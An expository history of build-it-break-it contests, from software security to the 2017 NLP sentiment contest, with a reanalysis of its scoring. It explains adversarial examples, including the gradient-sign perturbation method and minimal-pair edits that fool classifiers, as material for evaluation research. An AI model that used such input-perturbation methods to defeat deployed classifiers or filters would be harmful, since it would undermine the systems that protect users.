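# Build-it-break-it contests and early adversarial example writing in NLP

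## How language systems were tested in 2017, and why people began trying to break them

In a build-it-break-it contest, builders submit working systems and breakers write inputs meant to make them fail. The format comes from software security. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language, applied it to film reviews, fact checking and offensive messages, sometimes adding a round to repair the systems. Over the same years, other groups asked people to write trivia and reading questions that a particular model would get wrong.

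These efforts were a reaction to the way nearly everyone in the field tested language systems, a method that works as intended but has limits.

### The ordinary test

Researchers collect text, pay people to mark the right answers, and divide the result. They train the system on one part, the training data, and score it on another, the test data, which it has not seen. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, calls this separation the cardinal rule of experimentation in NLP. It compares breaking the rule to letting a student see the final exam in advance, after which a high mark no longer shows that the student learned anything. Many datasets also set aside development data, on which builders can check their progress.

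The division is often random. For the reading test *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 80 percent of 536 Wikipedia articles to training, 10 percent to development and 10 percent to testing.

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test items that the system gets right. Accuracy misleads when one answer is rare. If one web page in a thousand contains hate speech, a program that always answers "no" is 99.9 percent accurate but finds no hate speech. Researchers therefore also report F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the target class, and recall is the share of items in that class that the system flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either of them is low. In a Stanford course notebook, Potts reports that a simple classifier of film reviews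 has a precision of 0.746 and a recall of 0.789 on negative reviews, for an F1 of 0.767.

In reading tests, F1 measures the word overlap between the system's answer and the reference answer. If the reference is "Thomas Coke" and the system returns "Earl Thomas Coke", precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8.

### The tasks and the systems

Sentiment analysis is the task of deciding whether a piece of text is favourable or unfavourable. The standard data in 2017 came from *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013). Socher, Perelygin and colleagues took 11,855 sentences from film reviews and had three people rate every phrase in them. Accuracy on single sentences had stayed at about 80 percent for several years before their system reached 85.4 percent.

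In extractive reading comprehension, the system receives a passage and a question and must mark the part of the passage that answers the question. The SQuAD dataset has 107,785 such questions. One of them is "What causes precipitation to fall?" The passage says that precipitation "falls under gravity", so the right answer is "gravity".

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies how they are related. Suppose the premise is "A woman is playing the violin on a stage." The hypothesis "A woman is making music" follows from it (entailment), "The woman is asleep" conflicts with it (contradiction), and "The woman is famous" may or may not be true (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced SNLI, the best-known collection of these sentence pairs, which contains about 570,000.

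The systems that attempted these tasks differed mostly in how much they used word order. A bag-of-words model counts which words occur and ignores their order. A bag-of-n-grams model also counts short runs of words, so it can give "not good" its own weight. Convolutional networks pass a small filter along the sentence to detect patterns within a few neighbouring words. Recurrent networks process one word at a time and update a running summary. Socher and colleagues used a less common design, a recursive network, which combines words step by step along the sentence's grammatical tree. In late 2018 Google released BERT, a much larger network that first learns to predict hidden words in a large amount of unlabelled text, then learns from the labelled examples of a task. Most of the early contests tested the older kinds of system, and the later ones BERT and its relatives.

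Progress was fast by the ordinary test. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) records that the best F1 on SQuAD rose from 67.75 in August 2016 to above the human benchmark of 91.22 in September 2018. Rajpurkar and colleagues had first put human performance at 86.8. Few people in the field thought machines now read better than people, so the test had to be missing something.

### What a random split hides

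A random split gives the test data the same mix of sentences as the training data, so anything rare in training is also rare in testing. Negation is one example. A sentence in the data of Socher and colleagues says that a film "doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor". The sentence is critical, but nearly all of its emotional words are positive, so a model that only adds up words will label it positive.

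A classifier that ignores negation can still score well. Suppose that 2 percent of test sentences depend on a negation in this way, and that two classifiers each get 90 percent of the remaining sentences right. The first handles every negation correctly and scores 0.98 × 90 + 2 = 90.2 percent. The second ignores negation, gets all of those sentences wrong, and scores 88.2 percent. The defect can lower the score by at most these two points. In a test set of 1,000 sentences, that is 20 items, and the sampling error on a score near 90 percent is about 1.9 points either way, so a total inability to process the word "not" can be mistaken for chance variation.

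Averaging has the same effect during training. In *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) point out that the usual training procedure lowers the average error and counts all mistakes alike, so learning to handle anything infrequent does little to lower that average. They also use negation as their example. They contrast this with young children, who draw subtle distinctions that have little support in the language they have heard.

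Belinkov and Glass (2018) observe in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* that test data with natural frequencies is useful for judging the average case. If users send the system the same mix of sentences, a defect that lowers the test score by two points lowers performance for them by the same amount. But users do not always send the same mix, and the 2 percent of test sentences affected may be the ones somebody cares about most. Ettinger and colleagues add that some users will try to break any released system for fun.

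Random splits also hide a system's reliance on shortcuts. The people who wrote the data may have accidentally left a pattern in it, such as a word that tends to go with one label. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) explains that such a pattern then appears in both the training and test data, so a system can score better by using it. Inference datasets turned out to contain several such patterns.

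The best measurement of the gap came after the contests, in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020). Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues trained systems for seven tasks and compared their scores on a random split with their scores on similar but fresh text, such as the next day's tweets or newspaper articles from another agency. The random split overestimated performance on the fresh text in all seven tasks. They reported most results as error reduction, (s − b) / (1 − b), where s is the system's score and b is the score from guessing. On the task of detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, a classifier built on BERT had an error reduction of about 80 percent on the random split and 45 percent on new text. If guessing is right half the time, accuracy fell from roughly 90 percent to 72 percent.

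Worse, the random split could rank systems in the wrong order. When Søgaard and colleagues removed one component from a program that labels parts of speech, its score on the random split fell from 0.962 to 0.952, but its score on new text rose from 0.927 to 0.930. Choosing test items as unlike the training data as they could helped only somewhat, and the scores still overestimated performance on new text for four of the seven tasks.

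Belinkov and Glass recount that researchers in the 1990s wrote test suites by hand to cover grammatical phenomena systematically, and that the practice then lapsed for a couple of decades, perhaps because large-scale statistical scoring replaced it. A remark at a 2016 workshop revived interest, at least for the organisers of the 2017 contest. According to Ettinger and colleagues, some members of a panel there admitted that they could probably break any NLP system with very little effort.

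### Adversarial examples, in images and in text

By then, image recognition researchers had spent three years breaking their own systems. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change in pixel values that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found one for every sample they tried in every network they studied. The altered pictures looked the same as the originals to a person. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture in one figure "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues called such inputs adversarial examples.

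Random changes do not have this effect. On handwritten digits, changes computed against one small network also caused a second network to misread 20.3 percent of the images, while larger random noise caused the second network no errors. An input made to fool one model tends to fool others, which is called transfer. This matters later because breakers often had to write for systems they could not inspect.

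Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the attack cheap. Their method works out, for each pixel, whether raising its value would raise or lower the network's error, and then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the image, J is the error, and ∇ₓJ is the list of slopes of the error with respect to each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this works because networks behave in a largely linear way. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the nudges together shift the output by ε·m·n, so with enough pixels, many invisible changes add up to a large one. With ε at 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, a good digit classifier got 89.4 percent of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Training the same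 kind of network on altered images lowered the error rate to 17.9 percent. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers with excellent test scores to a Potemkin village, because they work well only on naturally occurring data. Researchers are still studying this weakness, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, object to histories of adversarial examples that begin with images. On their account, the earliest adversarial examples against a learned classifier were text. In 2004 and 2005, researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a filter without making it hard to read. Spammers were misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones.

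Spam is an unusually easy case, however. For text in general, Belinkov and Glass list several obstacles. An image attack minimises the distance between the original and the altered input, but there is no agreed measure of the distance between two sentences. It also uses gradients to adjust pixels slightly, whereas a word like "good" cannot be made slightly more like "fine". A program can compute a useful change to the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network, but the new list usually matches no word, so the program has to use the nearest real one. Readers will often notice the substitution.

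Worse, replacing a word may change the right answer. If someone replaces "good" with "bad" in a film review, a classifier that changes its label from positive to negative may be correct. Spammers didn't have this problem, because an advertisement with some innocent words added is still an advertisement. Somebody who understands the changed sentence has to confirm the new right answer, whereas a person who writes an input can supply the answer with it.

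### Beat the Machine

The idea of paying people to do this is older than the work on images. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost considered a firm that wants to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech, which are fewer than one in a thousand. If the firm's classifier is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds of page, someone checking pages at random must read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the classifier missed, and will also see about 1,000 false alarms. The usual shortcut is to check the pages on which the classifier is least certain. This finds near misses but overlooks cases where the classifier is confident and wrong, which Attenberg and colleagues called "unknown unknowns", a phrase they borrowed from Donald Rumsfeld.

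They responded with a game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers submitted web addresses they expected the classifier to misclassify, earning one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each one it did misclassify. Trusted judges decided what each page contained.

The first version did not work well, because workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. Attenberg and colleagues then showed them the classifier's decision immediately. Workers responded by looking for harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which are much easier to find, and some submitted random addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong about every one. So the researchers split the job into two tasks, one of them only for offensive pages that the classifier had labeled harmless. They also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, so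 workers earned the full 50 cents for a mistake made with near-total confidence and less for one made with lower confidence.

They tested the final design on two classifiers, against checkers who read a sample spread evenly over the classifier's confidence scores.

| Classifier | Errors among workers' submissions | Errors in the checkers' sample |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | over 25% | 16% |

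A quarter of the errors the workers found were severe, meaning the classifier had passed an offensive page as harmless with 100 percent confidence. The checkers mostly found near misses. The 27 percent figure measures how often the workers succeeded. It is a poor guide to how often the classifier fails in ordinary use, because the workers chose their pages and could see the classifier's decision before submitting them. Every later contest has the same limitation.

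Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the workers, who were paid amateurs, had merely collected unrelated oddities. They trained a new classifier only on the pages that the old one had misclassified, and it learned to separate the offensive pages from the harmless ones fairly well, so the pages must have had something in common. A classifier trained on the workers' finds did poorly on the errors that the checkers had found, and vice versa. The workers had found whole regions of the web that the original classifier got wrong and that the standard check had hardly touched.

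## The software security contest that supplied the format

Attenberg and colleagues paid people to find a classifier's mistakes but offered nothing for building a better classifier. Most software security contests also offered no reward for building. In a typical contest, the organisers hand out flawed programs, and teams compete to find and exploit the flaws. In 2014 Michael Hicks, Andrew Ruef and others at the University of Maryland started a contest, Build It, Break It, Fix It, that also rewards people for writing programs that withstand attack. In an early set of slides, *Build it, Break it, Fix it*, Hicks called it a fallacy to infer that people who can find vulnerabilities can build systems without them.

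The founders also wanted data on which languages, tools and working methods lead to secure software. Ruef, Hicks and colleagues complained in *Build It Break It* that companies had little such evidence. If many teams write the same program and then attack one another's versions, researchers can compare the teams' choices with their results. The comparison is useful only if the best program wins, so many of the rules exist to stop teams from winning in other ways. For instance, the contest scores speed and correctness as well as security, because otherwise a team could win with a program that is secure only because it does nothing.

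### The three phases

Each phase lasts about two weeks. In the first, builders write a program to meet a written specification, in any programming language. In spring 2015 the program had to keep a log of people entering and leaving the rooms of an art gallery. Anyone with the right password could add events or ask who was in which room, but a thief who had the log file without the password should not be able to read the log or alter it unnoticed. In the autumn, builders wrote the software for a cash machine and the bank it connects to. The attacker controlled the line between them and could read, change and insert messages.

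The choice of problem affects how likely the programs are to have security flaws. For a pilot in early 2014, the organisers asked for a secure parser, a program that reads a particular file format. Builders used languages that rule out the usual parser flaws, so the breakers had nothing to find. The gallery log also needed cryptography, which a safe language does not supply by itself.

In the second phase, breakers download every program that passed the basic tests, including its source code, and look for flaws. Each breaker sees the programs in a different random order and can file only a limited number of reports against each one, at first ten and later five. Both rules make it less likely that a program survives only because nobody looked at it. Most teams take part as both builders and breakers.

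In the third phase, builders see the reports against their own program and may repair it.

### What counts as proof

A breaker has to demonstrate a flaw. For an ordinary bug, the report lists commands and the output a correct program should give. The contest runs these commands on the target program and on a reference program written by the organisers, which they call the oracle. It accepts the report only if the oracle gives the expected output and the target program does not. In the gallery contest, 68 teams filed 24,796 reports, and this check automatically rejected 15,314 of them.

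Security flaws need different tests. To prove that a gallery log leaks information, a breaker predicts what the program would print for a query on a log file whose password and contents the organisers have kept secret. The organisers then run the query with the password and check the prediction.

For the cash machine problem, breakers wrote a program that intercepts messages between the machine and the bank. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack, based on a real one, in which this program records an encrypted deposit message and sends it a second time. The bank credits the account twice, and the attacker never needs to decrypt the message. The organisers then run the same customer commands through the reference programs with no attacker present, and the difference in balances proves the flaw.

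### The scoring

All points are multiples of a constant M, which the organisers set to 50. A builder earns M for each required test that the program passes and M/2 for each optional feature. On each speed test it earns

M × (worst − v) / (worst − best)

where v is the program's own time and "worst" and "best" are the slowest and fastest times in the contest. The fastest program therefore earns M and the slowest earns nothing.

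The builder then loses P points for each distinct flaw that breakers find. P is M/2 for a wrong output, M for a crash caused by misuse of memory, and 2M for a security failure such as leaked data. Breakers gain the points the builder loses, but N breakers who find the same flaw each receive only P/N. Splitting the points gives breakers a reason to look for flaws that others will miss and no reason to share what they find.

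Parker and colleagues illustrate the rules with three imaginary teams. All of them pass the required tests, which are worth 250 points, and their programs take 4, 5 and 9 seconds. Team 2's speed score is 50 × (9 − 5) / (9 − 4) = 40.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required tests | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Optional feature | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Speed | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Score before the attacks | 300 | 315 | 250 |
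| Flaw in its program | Security (−100) | Wrong output (−25) | Security (−100) |
| Who found the flaw | Teams 2 and 3 | Team 3 | Team 1 |
| Final builder score | 200 | 290 | 150 |
| Breaker score | 100 | 50 | 75 |

Team 2 wins as a builder and Team 1 as a breaker. Team 3 gets 75 points, with 50 for Team 1's flaw (half of the 100 available) and all 25 for Team 2's.

Now suppose that Team 3 had filed two reports of Team 2's error and Team 1 had filed one. Until Team 2 repairs something, these count as three flaws and Team 2 loses 75 points. If a single repair makes all three tests pass, the reports evidently had one cause, so Team 2 loses only 25 points and the two breakers get 12.5 each for that flaw. A judge checks that the repair corrects only one mistake, because a builder could otherwise combine several repairs and have unrelated reports counted as one flaw.

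The organisers had no reliable automatic way to tell which reports were duplicates, so they gave builders an incentive to show which ones were. Builders in the gallery contest resolved 2,252 reports with 375 fixes, or about six reports per fix. Judges needed a minute or two for most fixes, and one full-time organiser and two part-time helpers ran the whole contest.

Many builders fixed nothing. Across all teams, fixes covered only 23 percent of the accepted reports in the gallery contest and 38 percent in the cash machine contest. Teams with no chance of a prize had little reason to continue, and many contestants were taking an online course and needed only a passing score. Duplicate reports therefore kept counting against programs whose builders had stopped work, and Parker and colleagues concluded that the points lost to bugs were not a good measure of quality. In 2016 the organisers offered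 prizes further down the ranking, but this made no difference. In a university course with 14 teams, Fulton, Votipka and colleagues (2022, *Understanding the How and the Why*) instead merged the second and third phases and deducted points for every 24 hours that a known flaw went unrepaired.

### What the contests found

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) analysed the 2015 contests, in which 116 teams worked on the two problems. Parker and colleagues later added a 2016 contest about a database with many users, bringing the total to 156 teams. Most contestants came from the online course and averaged about ten years of programming experience.

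Programs in C and C++ did best before the attacks, mainly because they were fastest. In the longer analysis, they scored 112 points more than programs in languages such as Java and Go. Those languages are statically typed, so they check before a program runs that each operation suits its data, and they prevent the program from misusing memory. C and C++ leave memory largely to the programmer, which makes programs faster but allows errors that an attacker can exploit.

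After the attacks the order reversed. Breakers found a security flaw in 17 of the 21 C and C++ programs, and Parker and colleagues report that programs in the statically typed safe languages were 11 times less likely to have one. That figure is a ratio of odds, because it comes from a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome when the other factors stay the same. The odds of a flaw in a C or C++ program were 17 to 4, or 4.25. Dividing by 11 gives 0.39, which corresponds to a probability of 28 percent. So the chance of a flaw falls roughly from 81 percent to 28 percent, a factor of about three. The estimate of 11 is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 50.

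Memory errors seem to explain most of the difference between languages. When Ruef and colleagues stopped counting crashes as security flaws in the 2015 data, the choice of language no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Breakers who had also built a qualifying program found about four more security bugs than other breakers. In *Paper on Build It, Break It, Fix It Competition Sheds Light*, a news article from UMIACS, the university's computing institute, Hicks argued that people who have built a system may have insights into how it breaks that outsiders lack. He saw this as a lesson for the security industry, which often has outside experts check programs.

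That may be right, but the contest is weak evidence for it. Of the 141 breaker teams in the longer analysis, 115 had qualified as builders, 18 had tried and failed, and only eight had not tried. So the comparison group was mostly teams that could not finish a working program in time, and weaker programmers might well find fewer bugs even if building teaches nothing about breaking.

The result about languages has a similar weakness. Teams chose their own language, so those who chose C may have differed from the rest in ways nobody measured, such as how much they cared about speed. A model can adjust for years of experience, but it can't adjust for unmeasured differences like these. To establish causes, the organisers would have had to assign languages at random. In IEEE's *Michael Hicks on Why Building Security In Requires New Ways of Thinking* (2017), Hicks described plans for a controlled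 experiment comparing programmers trained in C and C++ with others who went on to learn a safer language.

A program with no reported flaws may still be insecure. In *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020) read 94 of the programs by hand and found 42 vulnerabilities that the breakers had not reported. They also sorted the flaws by cause. Simple slips, where the builder had the right idea but made a programming error, appeared in 21 percent of programs, and breakers exploited 97 percent of them. Misunderstandings of security, such as encrypting messages but doing nothing to stop an attacker from altering them, appeared in 78 percent of programs. Breakers exploited only 71 percent of the resulting flaws, so their reports made slips look more important than they were. Any contest in which breakers must demonstrate flaws will tend to favour those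 that are easy to show.

### What a specification settles

The written specification defines what a program should do, and the oracle checks each report against it. Hicks had first planned a looser method: his slides propose estimating whether a report is valid from how all the submitted programs behave on it, with human judges to arbitrate. The autumn 2014 contest persuaded the organisers that they needed an unambiguous judge, because any written specification will be vague in places. Several of the "fixes" that year were allowances for builders who had read an ambiguous passage differently.

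Disputes arose, but everyone could appeal to the same specification. The oracle could be wrong, so the organisers gave points to anyone who showed that it contradicted the specification. In 2016 they discovered, too late, that breakers could make ordinary errors in the database programs look like security failures, which were worth four times as many points. They reclassified those bugs before analysing the results.

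Organisers can also use tests to check the work of contestants that are AI systems. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked unattended for about 143 hours on existing open-source software, in which the organisers had planted most of the flaws. The systems had to find and repair flaws but did not build the software. An input that made a program crash or otherwise misbehave earned up to two points, and a repair earned up to six. The organisers tested each repair against the inputs found by all the teams, so a team could not pass by blocking only its own attack.

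Ettinger and colleagues applied the Maryland contest's format to language in 2017. Breakers still have a motive to search hard, and one set of attacks can still test many systems. But organisers cannot supply a reference program to judge the answers, because a program that always classified film reviews correctly is what the builders were trying to create. If a breaker writes that a film is "just what you would expect from this director", one reader will take this as praise and another as a complaint, and there is no specification to settle which reading is right. Ettinger and colleagues let the breakers label their own sentences, and later found some of the labels questionable.

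Repairs do not carry over well either. A programmer can add a check that makes the bank reject repeated messages, then rerun the reports to see which ones it resolves. A neural network's handling of negation depends on many learned weights, rather than a line of code, and many of those weights also affect other sentences. The usual repair is to train the network on more examples, which changes many weights at once. If three breaks disappear afterwards, they may still have had three different causes, and the system may now fail on sentences that it used to get right.

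Organisers of a language contest therefore cannot merge duplicates in this way, and a breaker could submit the same trick repeatedly. The 2017 contest dropped the repair phase and asked breakers for minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one small way, so that the difference would indicate the cause of a failure.

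## The 2017 Build It Break It contest for language systems

The panel remark behind the contest came from Chris Dyer, an NLP researcher, at the 2016 Workshop on Representation Learning for NLP. According to the contest's rules page, Dyer said one could construct a failing example for any linguistically naive model, and most of the panellists agreed. It bothered the organisers that everyone took this so lightly. They reasoned that if experts could make these systems fail so easily, the usual way of training and testing them had to be missing something.

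Allyson Ettinger, Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé III of the University of Maryland organised a contest based on the idea with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. The security contest also came from Maryland, and the organisers thanked its team on their contest's home page. They called the new contest "Build It Break It, The Language Edition" and presented the results in Copenhagen on 8 September 2017, at a workshop of EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences.

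The organisers wanted linguists to take part. In March 2017 the LINGUIST List, a mailing list for the profession, carried an announcement of the contest. On the home page, the organisers asked prospective breakers whether they were sick of hearing that language problems had been solved "when you know their models are too naive". Daumé hoped, according to UMIACS's *Daumé Co-Organizes Natural Language Processing Contest*, that participants would learn more of the linguistic theory that could help repair their systems.

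### The rules

The contest had three rounds. In the first, from 5 April to 5 May, builders made a system for one of two tasks. They could use the organisers' training data. Near the end of the round, they received the blind development data, a set of new sentences without answers. They ran their systems on these sentences and uploaded the predictions.

In the second round, from 8 to 15 May, breakers studied those predictions and wrote minimal pairs. One sentence in each pair had to come unaltered from the organisers' pool of sentences, and the other had to be a small edit of it. Ettinger and colleagues explain that this kept breakers within the style and subject of the data, so that the systems had a reasonable chance of success. Breakers also supplied the right answer for both sentences, and the organisers encouraged them to explain their reasoning for each edit.

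In the third round, the organisers shuffled all the sentences together and sent them to the builders, who had five days to run their systems unchanged and return the predictions.

Breakers in the security contest could read every program's source code, but those in the language contest saw only each system's answers to the development sentences. The organisers considered collecting the systems' code, which would have saved builders the second run, but decided to let builders do both runs themselves.

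In the security contest, breakers who found the same flaw split the points for it. In the language contest, breakers got full credit for a failure even if every other team had found it too, so the rules gave them no reason to look for failures that others had missed.

### Two tasks

The first task was sentiment analysis, classifying single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For training, the organisers used the treebank of Socher and colleagues, where each sentence has a score between 0 and 1. They counted scores below 0.4 as negative and scores above 0.6 as positive, and removed the sentences in between. This left 6,921 sentences, along with 166,738 shorter phrases with their own scores. The development data and the breakers' pool each had about 500 new sentences from reviews of films released between 2003 and 2005. The organisers paid online workers to label these sentences.

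The second task was question-answer driven semantic role labelling (QA-SRL). Semantic role labelling means working out who did what to whom in a sentence. It normally requires trained annotators and a fixed list of roles, but QA-SRL replaces the roles with ordinary questions. In one sentence from the data, a team called UCD became Dublin champions in 2006 "by beating St Vincents in the final". Given the question "Who beat someone?", the system must mark the answer, "UCD", in the sentence.

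A QA-SRL breaker could edit the sentence but not the question. In the organisers' example, "by beating St Vincents" becomes "when they beat St Vincents". The answer is still "UCD", but a system might now return "they" because it is next to the verb. The edited sentence had to contain an answer to the question, so a breaker could not shorten "Terry fed Parker" to "Parker was fed" and keep the question "Who fed Parker?"

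The organisers prepared 5,149 training sentences for QA-SRL and two further sets of 814, one for development and one for the breakers. No outside team built a system, and the organisers supplied a simple classifier. One breaker team, five people from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wrote pairs for it. Ettinger and colleagues report no scores for this half of the contest, so all the results below concern sentiment.

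### The systems and the breakers

Six sentiment systems faced the breakers' sentences, but contestants submitted only three of them. The simplest was a deliberately weak entry by Kyunghyun Cho of New York University. It uses only the 100,000 most frequent single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and averages the numbers that represent them before predicting the sentiment (Cho 2017, *Strawman*). Cho trained five copies, each in 10 to 20 minutes on a laptop, and averaged their outputs.

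*BIBI System Description* (Li, Cohn and Baldwin, 2017) describes the two convolutional networks that the University of Melbourne entered. They had the same design, but one was trained on labelled phrases and the other on whole sentences. Li and colleagues suspected that the sentence-based network had memorised chance patterns in its smaller training set. For instance, it might treat "the performance is" as praise because those words appeared more often in favourable reviews.

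To have more targets, the organisers added three systems of their own choosing.

| System | Supplied by | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Cho | Runs of one or two words, small neural network |
| Phrase-based CNN | Melbourne | Convolutional network trained on phrases |
| Sentence-based CNN | Melbourne | The same design trained on sentences |
| Bag-of-n-grams | Organisers | Runs of up to three words, linear classifier |
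| DCNN | Organisers | Convolutional network from Oxford (2014) |
| RNTN | Organisers | The recursive network of Socher and colleagues (2013) |

The DCNN and the RNTN had been strong systems on the ordinary test, though neither was the best available by 2017. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017) lists accuracies of 86.8 percent for the DCNN and 85.4 percent for the RNTN.

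Four teams competed as sentiment breakers. A team of two from Utrecht University and a larger one from Ohio State University wrote their pairs by hand. The Melbourne team, which also competed as a builder, used a program to choose and replace words. VTeX, a company in Vilnius, used a neural network to rewrite sentences and then picked out the usable results.

### Why a break needs one right answer and one wrong

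A system breaks on a pair only if it gets exactly one of the two sentences right. It does not matter which one. To see the reason for this rule, take one of the organisers' examples:

- "I love this movie!" (positive)
- "I'm mad for this movie!" (positive)

Suppose a system classifies the first sentence correctly but labels the second negative. The sentences are otherwise nearly identical, so the change from "love" to "mad for" must have caused the error, most likely because the system treated "mad" as meaning angry. If the system had got both sentences wrong, the cause could be anything, including a problem with the original sentence unrelated to the edit.

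The organisers suggested that breakers check whether an edit was small enough by asking what specifically they could conclude about the system's linguistic ability if it handled only one of the two sentences, the original or the edited version. A breaker who rewrites half the sentence cannot answer this, but some breakers made changes that large.

Because a system can answer only "positive" or "negative", it breaks on a pair whose edit reverses the sentiment exactly when it gives both sentences the same answer, having missed a change that mattered. When the edit leaves the sentiment alone, as in the example above, the system breaks exactly when its two answers differ, having reacted to a change that should have made no difference. This follows from the rule, though the contest's papers do not spell it out. A program that answered "positive" to everything would break on every pair whose sentiment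 was reversed and on none whose sentiment stayed the same.

A low break rate is not always a good sign, because a system can avoid breaking by getting both sentences in a pair wrong. Two of the six systems apparently did this fairly often. Mahler, Cheung and colleagues (2017) report in *Breaking NLP*, their paper for Ohio State, that the RNTN and the DCNN sometimes answered "neutral", which was never a right answer in this contest. When a system missed both sentences for this reason, the breakers got nothing. Builders received two scores: the percentage of test cases that broke the system, and its average F1 over all of the breakers' sentences, original and edited. Only the first has this weakness, because every wrong answer lowers the F1 score, whatever happened on the other half of the pair.

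### The breakers' scores

The score of breaker j is an average over the N systems, here six:

score(j) = (1/N) × Σᵢ sᵢ × b(i, j) / |Dⱼ|

Here, sᵢ is the strength of system i, b(i, j) is the number of the breaker's test cases that broke that system, and |Dⱼ| is the number of test cases the breaker submitted. The fraction is a break percentage, which the organisers multiplied by strength so that breaking a good system would count for more than breaking a bad one.

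| Breaker | Score | Systems' average F1 on its original sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Utrecht | 31.17 | 0.84 |
| Ohio State | 28.66 | 0.79 |
| Melbourne | 19.28 | 0.75 |
| VTeX | 7.48 | 0.83 |

The papers differ on what "strength" means. Ettinger and colleagues define it as the system's accuracy on the development data. Li and colleagues describe it as the system's F1 on the original, unedited sentences in a breaker's pairs, and Mahler and colleagues as F1 on original sentences.

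The published scores fit F1 better than development accuracy as the measure of strength. A system's development accuracy is the same whichever team attacks it, and Utrecht and Ohio State each broke the six systems at fairly even rates. If strength were development accuracy, dividing each team's score by its average break percentage should therefore give almost the same number for both teams. Instead, it gives 0.84 for Utrecht (31.17 / 37.2) and 0.79 for Ohio State (28.66 / 36.3). These match the F1 figures in the table, and the gap is too large for any single set of accuracies to produce.

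This matters because, if strength depends on the breaker's own selection, a breaker scores higher by starting from sentences that the systems handle well. Utrecht's originals were easier than Ohio State's, which explains most of its lead. If the F1 on its originals had been 0.79, Utrecht would have scored about 29.4, less than a point ahead of Ohio State.

The formula also rewards breakers for leaving out doubtful pairs. Because it uses a percentage, such pairs can only lower a breaker's average, whereas in the security contest every additional flaw earned points. The organisers had asked for 100 pairs. Ohio State wrote 99, including 12 in which the edit kept the sentiment the same. None of those 12 pairs broke more than three systems, and three of the pairs broke none. Without them, the team would have had a higher average break rate than Utrecht, which submitted about half as many pairs.

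### The builders' scores

| System | Test cases that broke it, as published | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | 25.43% | 0.528 |
| Phrase-based CNN | 24.39% | 0.518 |
| Bag-of-n-grams | 24.74% | 0.510 |
| Sentence-based CNN | 28.57% | 0.490 |
| DCNN | 25.09% | 0.483 |
| RNTN | 25.96% | 0.457 |

Strawman had the best F1, ahead of two networks that were notable advances when they appeared. It came fourth on break percentage, and the phrase-based CNN came first.

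All six F1 scores are close to what guessing would produce. In Ohio State's set, 87 of the 99 pairs had one positive and one negative sentence. If the other teams' pairs were similar, someone tossing a coin would have scored about 0.5. First place is therefore not much of an achievement, and it doesn't show that counting words is the best way to analyse sentiment. Cho called the result reasonable for such a simple system and listed "clear holes" in it. For example, the system can't capture the meaning of an expression longer than two words if that meaning differs from that of its parts.

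On the original sentences, the systems' average F1 was between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on the breaker, so they were not guessing on everything, and most of their errors must have come from the edited sentences. Mahler and colleagues plotted the results for the original and edited sentences in their own pairs separately, and every system did far worse on the edited ones.

### Counting sentences or counting pairs

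The break percentages in the table are hard to reconcile with another published figure. Ettinger and colleagues report that between 24 and 29 percent of test cases broke each system, while Mahler and colleagues report that Ohio State's pairs broke the systems 72.6 percent of the time. Better pairs from Ohio State cannot explain the gap. The team contributed 99 of the contest's 287 pairs, and 72.6 percent of 99 is about 72, or 25 percent of 287. If both figures counted the same thing, the other three teams' pairs would almost never have broken a system.

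The per-team percentages that Li and colleagues published resolve this. The figure for Ohio State's test cases against Strawman is 35.35 percent. Ohio State's 99 pairs contain 198 sentences, and 35.35 percent of 198 is 70. Evidently whoever calculated the percentage divided the number of breaks by the number of sentences. This method can never give more than 50 percent, because each pair has two sentences but counts as at most one break. Dividing the 70 breaks by the 99 pairs gives 70.7 percent.

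The same correction works for every team. Melbourne reported 42 pairs. Utrecht's percentages are all whole multiples of 1/98 and VTeX's of 1/194, which implies 49 and 97 pairs. The four sets add up to 287 pairs, or 574 sentences, and with these numbers the breaks for each system add up to the published total. The sentence count also fits Cho's statement that the gap of about one percentage point between Strawman and the best system amounted to six cases, since six is about 1 percent of 574.

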